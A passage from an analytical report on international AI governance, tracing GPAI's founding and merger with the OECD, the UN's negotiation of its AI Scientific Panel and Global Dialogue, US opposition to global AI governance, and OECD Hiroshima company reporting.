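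The OECD and UNESCO also follow up their Recommendations differently. In 2020 the OECD opened an online observatory where governments report their AI policies. By January 2024 its database covered 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, so officials could look up what other countries had tried. UNESCO has put more effort into helping individual governments. Its readiness assessment reviews a country's laws, institutions and skills, and dozens of countries have used it, many of them developing countries with few AI specialists in government. Neither organisation's Recommendation gave it the power to inspect AI developers.

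### The Franco-Canadian panel

In June 2018, a month after the OECD decided to set up its expert group, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for a different kind of body, an international study group of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. The group was meant to work independently, with a small permanent staff, and become a global reference point for research on AI and its effects.

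By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science for governments. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports at its members' request and "guide AI policy development". Neither this mandate nor the June statement mentioned democracy. But in May 2019 the two governments published a draft declaration that would commit members to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions", which China could hardly have signed in good faith.

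Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest in the draft, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country missing. At the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, leaders acknowledged the proposal, now called the Global Partnership on AI. In October, French President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would have expert centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

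### Why the United States joined

The United States was still refusing to join the partnership in January 2020, when *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) described the dispute. Lynne Parker, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology. She also said it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose principles the United States had endorsed and did not find too restrictive. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI. France and Canada said they had designed the partnership to complement the OECD's work.

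Parker's second objection had some merit, since the OECD already had AI principles and was about to launch its own network of experts. But the two objections are hard to reconcile, because if the partnership merely repeated the OECD's work, it was unlikely to restrict American companies any more than the OECD did.

On 28 May 2020 the G7's technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership with the United States as a member. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons for joining, which appear in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He accused China of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties and said that democracies needed shared principles in response. He also said that the members had narrowed the partnership's task, and that American negotiators had pushed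 hard to establish that it would neither set standards nor make policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), published the day before the agreement, presented the partnership as a project of democracies and contrasted it with the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI.

Wyckoff's Brookings essay is blunter about the American motives, saying that the United States wanted to shape the new body from within and build a coalition that would isolate China. The United States also supported the link to the OECD and proposed the OECD's principles as the foundation. According to Wyckoff, American membership also led to the change of name, because the Trump administration disliked the old name's resemblance to that of the climate panel. But WIRED was already using the new name in January, months before the United States joined. If Wyckoff is right about the reason, Canada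 and France made that concession before they got anything in return.

### The founders and the terms of entry

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Of the countries, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed members to human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". It also set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

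A country that wanted to join GPAI later had to accept the OECD's principles, but it did not have to adhere to the OECD Recommendation. It could instead accept the word-for-word copy of the principles annexed to GPAI's terms of reference. India, Senegal and Serbia evidently did this, since none of them had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023.

China never joined GPAI. It had accepted the same five principles in the G20 a year before GPAI's launch, so the principles alone can't have kept it out. The stronger obstacles were political. Canada and France had written democratic institutions into their 2019 draft, and the United States joined partly to counter China. The existing members were therefore unlikely to admit China, and China had little reason to apply.

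### What went wrong

GPAI had four main troubles, and three of them go back to compromises its founders made before the launch.

The first problem was control. According to Wyckoff, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and accepted the OECD as host mainly for legal and administrative convenience. Their centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups and the wider body of experts. Other members concluded that the two founders were in charge, and neither those members nor the OECD's specialists had a clear way to contribute. Wyckoff's former employer gained from the merger that followed, so this diagnosis warrants some caution. But the merger negotiators also found the centres a sensitive subject. In June 2024 the members approved the terms only on condition that the drafters clarify the centres' role.

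The mission was even less clear. Many of the experts believed that they would recommend policy, as the mandate of December 2018 had suggested. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments would make policy elsewhere, such as at the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should provide practical tools to implement it. The founders never settled this disagreement. Wyckoff blames it for frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts went ahead with a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. The vagueness probably helped the partnership start, because Canada and France could keep their ambition and the United States could say that it had removed the part it disliked.

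GPAI was also short of money. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it almost impossible to pay into centres that belonged to another government. The uncertain funding led to high staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 the contribution to GPAI's secretariat was €54,000 per member, according to GPAI's 2024 concept note on its future. Full payment by all 29 members would have raised less than €1.6 million. The centres also had national funding, which the other members did not control.

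The fourth problem was the hosting agreement. The OECD housed the secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a replacement that year but failed. The concept note records the failure without giving a reason. The members then extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 to allow time to find a permanent solution.

GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers, and Wyckoff calls this growth its most demonstrable success. It was a diplomatic achievement for a body with little money and few results to offer, though it may also show that membership required little of governments.

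### The merger of July 2024

A working group of 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and find a new host for its secretariat, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work. In March the members chose to combine. They approved the detailed terms on 26 June, four days before the old hosting arrangement expired, and gave ministers two days to object in writing, with silence counting as consent.

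Ministers announced the new partnership in New Delhi on 3 July. It kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

| Subject | Terms of the merger |
|---|---|
| Decisions | By consensus of all members |
| New members | By consensus, on conditions such as adherence to the OECD's AI principles |
| Status of non-OECD members | "Equal footing" in discussions and decisions |
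| Money | Mainly the OECD's core budget, plus an initial €20,000 a year from each member that does not pay into it |
| Expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo | National funding, a seat on a steering group and observer status in the main body |
| Companies, unions and civil society | Part in discussions, no part in decisions |

These terms dealt with most of the old complaints. The secretariat gained a more stable budget, and the fee fell by more than half. The centres could still propose projects, but they needed the members' approval to publish anything under the GPAI name. The mission now included policy work, because the partnership included the OECD group that develops AI policy.

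Members' equal footing in the partnership does not extend to the OECD's budget. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's, and only the OECD Council can adopt that. India can block a new member or a report in the partnership, but it has no vote on the OECD budget that pays for most of the work.

The merger also made explicit the rules that would apply to China. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) observed that new members need consensus, so any one country can veto a candidate. Officials did not comment on whether China might join, but said they wanted more developing countries as members, particularly in Africa. The OECD described the partners as countries that "share similar approaches to AI opportunities and risks", a description that would be hard to apply to China.

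### Did shared values make agreement possible, or just easy?

Wyckoff attributes the OECD's success to its members' like-mindedness. Small groups of similar countries move quickly, avoid gridlock and diluted texts, and can lay the ground for wider agreements, as the OECD's principles did for the G20's. There is good evidence for this. The United States and the members of the European Union disagree about how far to regulate AI, but they adopted a common text within a year and revised its central definition in weeks. The negotiators trusted each other enough not to reopen the whole text whenever someone proposed a change. The Geneva weapons talks, under a similar consensus rule, took almost thirteen years to agree on a description of their subject.

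The opposite view is that members agreed easily because they left out the hard questions. The principles do not require governments to regulate or companies to stop doing anything in particular. The European Union could pass a binding AI law while the United States argued against such laws, and both could say they were following the principles. In the OECD's 2024 review, some adherents said their main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures, and one doubted whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier AI. This is thin evidence, since only 17 governments answered the review's question about the opportunities of advanced AI and, by the review's count, only seven answered the one about the risks. But it comes from governments that had accepted the text and had no obvious reason to criticize it.

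Countries did not need shared values to agree on principles this general. The best evidence is the G20, where China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted the five principles within 18 days of the OECD adopting them. UNESCO's members, whose values differ even more, agreed on a longer text that was stricter on surveillance.

They may still have been necessary for the drafting. The G20 had a finished text to work from, and if China and Russia had been full partners in writing it, the reference to democratic values might well have disappeared. UNESCO, a universal body, did draft principles from scratch, but it took twice as long and worked without the United States.

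GPAI is the stronger evidence that shared values don't guarantee agreement. Its members had all accepted the OECD's principles, and they didn't need China's agreement because it wasn't a member. They still couldn't settle what the body was for, who should run it and who should pay, and their talks on a new hosting agreement failed. These questions of power and money were much easier than the ones that frontier risk raises, such as how much danger is unreasonable, who tests a new model and which governments see the results. Neither the OECD's principles nor UNESCO's Recommendation resolves those harder questions, so the success of either text is little evidence that its members could.

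## How the UN negotiated its AI panel and dialogue, 2023 to early 2026

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI and gave it a year to recommend how governments should manage AI internationally. GPAI had left out China, and UNESCO had written its Recommendation without the United States, so the UN was the natural place to bring both countries into one process on civilian AI. This seemed to work for almost two years. Each country took an AI resolution through the General Assembly in 2024. Neither asked for a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but a month later the United States rejected global governance of AI outright.

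### What the Advisory Body recommended

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, and the UN says that it picked them from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, their final report, came out in September 2024. It represents a "majority consensus", so no member had to agree with every point. It recommends seven things:

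- a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks emerged
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents if they wished
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network of centres offering training, computing power and data
- a global fund to help poorer countries get access to AI
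- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six

The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly about sharing the benefits of AI. The report's reason for this emphasis is that developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large models.

The Advisory Body considered an international agency for AI but decided not to recommend one for the time being. It also did not propose what it called the "harder" functions, such as monitoring, verification and enforcement. People it consulted had said that states would first need to accept treaty obligations and that nobody had yet made the case for such functions, though some disagreed and wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body said its conclusion might change if the risks became more acute, but it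 deliberately focused on near-term risks and took no position on whether the worst predictions about AI were likely. Its proposals would therefore have given governments better information about frontier risk and a place to discuss it, but no means of controlling it.

### What the count of 118 states measures

The Advisory Body's main evidence for a UN role was a count of the countries involved in AI diplomacy elsewhere. It found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven non-UN initiatives, while seven countries had taken part in all of them. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, only G7 members could have taken part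 in all seven.

A country counted as a participant only if it had individually endorsed the relevant text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The Advisory Body said that it had left out UNESCO's Recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions. All 193 UNESCO members had adopted the Recommendation, so including it would have cut the 118 to almost zero. The count also covers only initiatives that span several regions, so it excludes work such as the African Union's 2024 AI strategy.

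The figure of 118 countries is good evidence that most of the world had no part in the forums where rich countries discussed AI, but weaker evidence that those forums excluded them. Some of the texts, including the OECD's, were open to later adherents, and the count does not distinguish governments that wanted to join from those that never asked. The seven initiatives also overlap heavily. The G7 countries also belong to the G20, the OECD and GPAI, so a country outside that circle could be missing from several initiatives for a single reason.

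The count of 118 countries absent from existing forums is weakest as an argument about frontier risk, because the two governments that matter most to that risk, the United States and China, were among the other 75. Both had endorsed the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration. An accident or attack involving a frontier model could still harm the 118, which is a fair reason to give them a voice. But their absence does not explain why the existing forums had failed to control frontier risk, and including them would not be enough to fix that failure.

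### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

While the Advisory Body was still working, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The first came from the United States and the second from China.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Main concern | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity |
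| Sensitive matter it avoided | Criticism of any particular government's use of AI | Any mention by name of American export controls |
| What both left out | Military AI, binding duties, a new institution, limits on the most capable models | The same |

Sierra Leone's foreign minister later told the Security Council that 120 states had co-sponsored the American resolution, according to a machine-made transcript, the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The resolution asked governments to respect human rights throughout an AI system's life. China could accept this because the text did not name any country or set up a way to check compliance. The Chinese resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Readers could take that as a complaint about American restrictions on advanced chip sales, but the United States could equally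 read it as a general endorsement of open markets.

Each government thus let through a resolution on the other's favourite subject. Neither gave up much, since the texts were not binding and did not touch the things the two were competing over. The exchange showed that they could agree in the Assembly on wording about AI, but not whether they could agree on what a developer should do before releasing a dangerous model.

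### From the Global Digital Compact to a first draft

At the UN's Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, governments adopted the non-binding Pact for the Future, which included an annex on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. Article 56 of the Compact commits states to establish a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Article 57 left the details to later negotiations under two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments had therefore agreed in principle to the Advisory Body's first two recommendations within days of its report, but they put off deciding who would choose the experts and who would pay them.

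Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment. A large majority of states voted not to consider the amendment, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the Geneva weapons talks, the same objection could have blocked the whole text.

The General Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators. They first consulted member states on 17 January 2025, then issued a paper of possible elements on 28 February and a "zero draft" on 19 March, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). Negotiators read through the zero draft five times before the first revision appeared in May.

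### What negotiation removed

| Subject | February and March 2025 | May to July 2025 | Adopted text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's task | Horizon scanning and early warnings, then assessments that include AI's capabilities | Less detail on both bodies from June | One annual summary of existing research, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the February paper | An explicit exclusion from late June | Both bodies limited to non-military AI |
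| Choice of experts | A selection committee, then two panels of experts with different appointment rules | 40 experts chosen by a committee of 20 | The Secretary-General recommends 40 and the Assembly appoints them |
| Result of the dialogue | Non-binding outputs, then a co-chairs' summary | A resolution on AI governance, then a declaration | A co-chairs' summary each year and talks on "common understandings" |

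The panel's mandate shrank most in the parts that bear on frontier risk. In February the co-facilitators suggested in the UN's *Elements Paper* (2025) that the panel should look ahead and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The March draft dropped that phrase but still included assessments of AI's capabilities and outputs quick enough to keep up with the field. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), commenting on that draft on behalf of business, wanted the text to say clearly that the panel would not conduct new research. The resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), has the panel "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on opportunities, risks and impacts. It does not mention capabilities, and it requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The chamber got what it wanted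 on new research, though others may have asked for the same thing.

These cuts mostly removed instructions rather than permissions. The panel can still write a thematic brief whenever it thinks one necessary, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, so it could warn governments about a new danger if it had evidence. Getting that evidence is harder, because the resolution gives the panel no right to test a model or see a company's internal results. Experts who can only summarise existing research will usually know less about a new frontier model than the company that built it.

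Each successive draft excluded military AI more firmly. The second revision, which the UN (2025) published on 4 June, only described the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain. Three weeks later, the third revision explicitly limited the resolution itself to that domain, as the internet policy observatory Digital Watch noted in *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The final text applies the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do. This kept the Geneva weapons dispute out of the new bodies. But a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks is useful to both criminals and armies, so the panel may have difficulty assessing such a model without addressing its military uses.

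Governments argued hardest over who would choose the experts. The March draft would have created an Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, and an Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the Assembly, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. The Expert Committee would have run the work, and the Advisory Committee would have contributed to it. The revision of 15 May merged the two into a single panel of 40, to be chosen by an appointment committee with ten members elected by states and ten picked by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). CADE is a civil-society project on internet governance.

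*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the disagreement behind these changes. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. Many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to shape the panel, so that they would help set norms rather than only follow them. The final text is a compromise. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes the whole list of members, taking account of governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term.

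The nationality rule is awkward for the panel's work on frontier risk, because at most four of the 40 experts can come from the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. The panel has to find most of its expertise elsewhere. Experts from other countries may still know the models well, and a panel full of Americans and Chinese would have little credibility with the other 191 UN members.

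Negotiators also changed the dialogue's planned outcome. In June, the third revision provided for consultations on "a Resolution on AI governance", which the Assembly would adopt before it reviewed the Compact (UN, 2025). The fourth revision, issued on 17 July, replaced the resolution with a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse (UN, 2025). The adopted text mentions neither. Under it, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas".

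The co-facilitators, ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, had hoped to finish in July. They called the fourth revision the final draft and placed it under a silence procedure, so it would stand unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). At least one state presumably objected, because a fifth revision followed in August. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

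The resolution gave both bodies modest mandates. The dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside an existing UN event, although the Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven themes, and others include skills, human rights and open-source software. The themes do not include the Advisory Body's idea that governments could use the dialogue to report AI incidents. Neither body is guaranteed to last, since the resolution says only that the Assembly "may" consider continuing them at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

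No one got everything they wanted. The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, had wanted strong provisions on capacity-building, a real part in nominations, a clear outcome from the dialogue and some assurance that the bodies would continue. It joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up these priorities. According to a UN summary of the meeting, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the result showed that the UN was still relevant. The United States could have called a vote on the AI resolution but did not, although the same summary shows that it called one that day on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it.

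### The American rejection

The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue. Under the resolution, the launch was an informal opening, though some reports called it the first dialogue. The first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States in the Council debate. In 2020 he had explained why the United States was joining GPAI, but he told the Council that it would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and other reports.

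The UN's own summary and transcript give the phrase as "centralized control *in* global governance", which would leave room for less centralised governance. But a month later the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) repeated the phrase with "and" instead of "in", and called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios shortened the message to "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

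Kratsios argued that a good future with AI depended on free citizens, independent nations and cooperation between statesmen, not on bureaucratic management. In his view, broad regulation would stifle innovation and concentrate power, making it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed "so-called existential risk", social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations. He said the United States would instead help its partners build their own AI systems on American technology.

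The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation among like-minded countries but criticizes many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). CSIS notes that the plan also warns of growing Chinese influence over these efforts.

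Much of this criticism doesn't fit the bodies the UN had just created. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue is a two-day meeting that ends in a summary, so they do not amount to centralised control. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction. An earlier draft would have led to a resolution on AI governance, and the adopted text still calls for talks on common understandings. The Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly, so those understandings could easily reflect Chinese preferences more than American ones, though they would not bind the United States.

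The objection to existential risk is the more serious obstacle for a frontier-risk dialogue. Earlier in the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that AI might one day escape human control irreversibly and that governments should prepare for this even if the probability was small. Governments can discuss a danger while disagreeing about how likely it is, but they can't do much if the United States, one of the two most important participants, regards the subject itself as an obstacle to progress. By June 2026, however, a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" while still opposing global standards, Nextgov reported.

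### How other governments responded

China's vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke just before Kratsios, took almost the opposite position. Ma wanted the UN to play "a central role in global AI governance" and welcomed the panel and the dialogue. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American controls on technology exports. China had kept that phrase out of its own resolution a year earlier. At the launch the next day, China said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

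Spain, which had co-led the negotiations, also defended the UN's role. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that the American delegation clashed with the many leaders calling for urgent cooperation on AI. Guterres stressed that every country would now have a seat at the table. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch even though the US government stayed away, according to CSIS. Meta, however, urged other countries to follow the American action plan.

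Russia did not welcome the American view or a larger role for the Security Council. Its representative said that AI in general was hard to fit into the Council's mandate and that Western states held too many of the Council's fifteen seats. Slovenia, by contrast, wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI. If the Council took up frontier risk, it would face doubts, on different grounds, from the United States and Russia, both of which hold vetoes.

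CSIS attributes China's enthusiasm to self-interest. Rules that need broad agreement would dilute American influence, and supporting the UN wins China goodwill among developing countries while the United States withdraws. This is probably right, but China's support still has some value, because a government that has praised a forum for years loses some credibility if it then refuses to answer questions there. But China has not shown that it would discuss the risks of its own frontier models in front of 192 other governments.

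### The vote on the panel

Guterres submitted his list of 40 experts in early 2026. The Assembly often appoints experts without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. In February the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 members did not vote.

| Country | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The panel and the dialogue are an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence |
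| Paraguay | Against | None in the UN's summary of the meeting |
| Ukraine | Abstained | It supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia |
| Tunisia | Abstained | None in the UN's summary of the meeting |

According to the UN summary, the American representative said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This complaint was broader than the one about control, because it meant that the UN should not be working on AI, however weak its powers. It was also hard to reconcile with the resolution of March 2024, through which the United States had itself brought AI to the Assembly.

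Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role in a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone. It abstained, and at the same meeting it joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

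The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, answered the American argument about sovereignty by saying AI created a degree of interdependence that no state could govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote was held at all.

The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. Britain asked the experts to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. If the panel follows China's advice, it will please most of the Assembly but have less time for frontier risk.

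### Who pays

In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly created two bodies but gave them no budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on staff across the UN system. The March draft also included no new money, but it proposed an identifiable team, a secretariat staffed from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, like those of the Advisory Body.

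Everything else depends on donations. The resolution encourages states, companies, foundations and others to contribute, particularly towards travel for people from developing countries. Spain offered to host the panel's first meeting in person. Voluntary funding lets willing governments act without waiting for a budget vote, but it can stop at any time. AI companies can also help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of their products. The resolution requires contributions to be made public but doesn't limit their size.

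"Existing resources" were also shrinking. In January 2026 Guterres warned members of an "imminent financial collapse". They had ended 2025 owing the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, most of it due from the United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of that budget. Part of the problem was a UN rule that required the organisation to credit members for unspent money, even when it was unspent because they had never paid it. New work on AI therefore had to compete with existing programmes for staff whom the UN was already struggling to pay.

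American withdrawals added to the uncertainty. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave, or stop funding, 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. The list included the UN's trade and development body and the UN University, which both study AI, and the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work. The AI working group that the Secretary-General is to use under resolution 79/325 is part of the Board's structure. The United States had no seat on the Board, so the order could affect the Board only through funding.

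The United States was already due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It did not put the ITU on the January list, although the first dialogue met alongside the ITU's summit in Geneva. The withdrawals removed American support from several UN bodies that work on AI, but the United States stayed in the one most closely connected with technical standards.

### Rules and rivalry

Quite a few of the UN's problems stem from its own limitations rather than great-power politics, and would remain even if the United States had supported both bodies throughout. The panel would still have a strict limit on members from each country and no right to inspect companies. The dialogue would still cover seven themes in two days, because a forum for 193 states has to address what most of them care about, and most have no frontier developer and badly need skills and computing power. American support would have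 eased the cash shortage, but the rule on unspent money would still have caused trouble whenever any large contributor paid late.

The American opposition has little to do with UN rules. The rules were the same in March 2024, when the United States led a resolution on AI, and in February 2026, when it voted against the panel. Between those dates, the government in Washington changed, and so did its view of competition with China. The rules also gave the United States no veto, and the appointment went ahead despite its vote against the list.

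It is harder to say who was responsible for the loss of the early warnings and the planned resolution on AI governance. Developing countries had enough votes to pass a stronger text in August 2025, but the co-facilitators sought consensus, and each round of bargaining removed something. If the aim was to keep the United States' support, it failed within a month. But consensus also kept the European Union and the Group of 77 in support of a single panel, even though they disagreed over who should choose the experts. If one side had forced a text on the other, many scientists and governments might have ignored the resulting panel.

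Military AI was excluded more because the great powers agreed than because they were rivals. The United States and China had each left it out of their 2024 resolutions, and both preferred to discuss weapons elsewhere. When the Assembly reviews the Compact after September 2027, it could vote to revise the panel's mandate, the dialogue's timetable and much of the funding, but it could not make the United States take part.

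## The OECD's company reporting and enlarged partnership, 2023 to 2026

Neither the UN's Scientific Panel nor the OECD has the right to see AI companies' internal results. But since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of smaller organisations have answered an OECD questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD has published their answers. GPAI, which merged with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024, has also begun to admit new members. Neither project includes China, and the current rules don't allow Chinese developers to submit a report.

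### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the process. The code asks developers to take 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards.

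The code is voluntary, and the G7 has no permanent staff to check which companies follow it. In March 2024 the G7 countries promised to develop a way of monitoring the code, and then asked the OECD to design one (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies on 7 February 2025.

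The first version had 39 questions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, published by Brookings) lists the seven subjects they covered: how an organisation identifies and tests for risks, secures its systems, informs users about the systems' limits, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research and uses AI for wider social benefit. Many were yes-or-no questions about an organisation's practices, and the organisation could decide how much to explain.

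The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 28 May 2026. It has more tick-box questions, separates companies that develop models from those that only use them, and includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

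### Who checks the answers

Companies vouch for their own answers. Under the pilot's rules, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD promises even less on its current website, where it says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them.

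A company that never reports faces no penalty, but one that has reported can lose its place on the OECD's list of participants if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts against what it reported. If OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, they would probably need a journalist, a regulator or an employee to tell them that a company had acted against its report.

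Even the annual reporting deadline seems loose. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had not reported again by 30 November 2026, each more than a year after its last report. They included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged in May to use the new version. Their old reports were still on the OECD's website.

### Who has reported

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
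|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9: ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | 8: Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
| United States | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake | 7: Anthropic, Felaris Global, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SUHUL |
| France | 0 | 10: Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
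| Canada | 2: TELUS, TELUS Digital | 4: Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| Germany | 2: Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai | 1: Data Privacy and AI |
| South Korea | 1: Fayston Preparatory School | 2: By My Side Labs, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Others | 4: AI21 (Israel), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania), Milestone (Denmark) | 3: Criteo (Luxembourg), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania) |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

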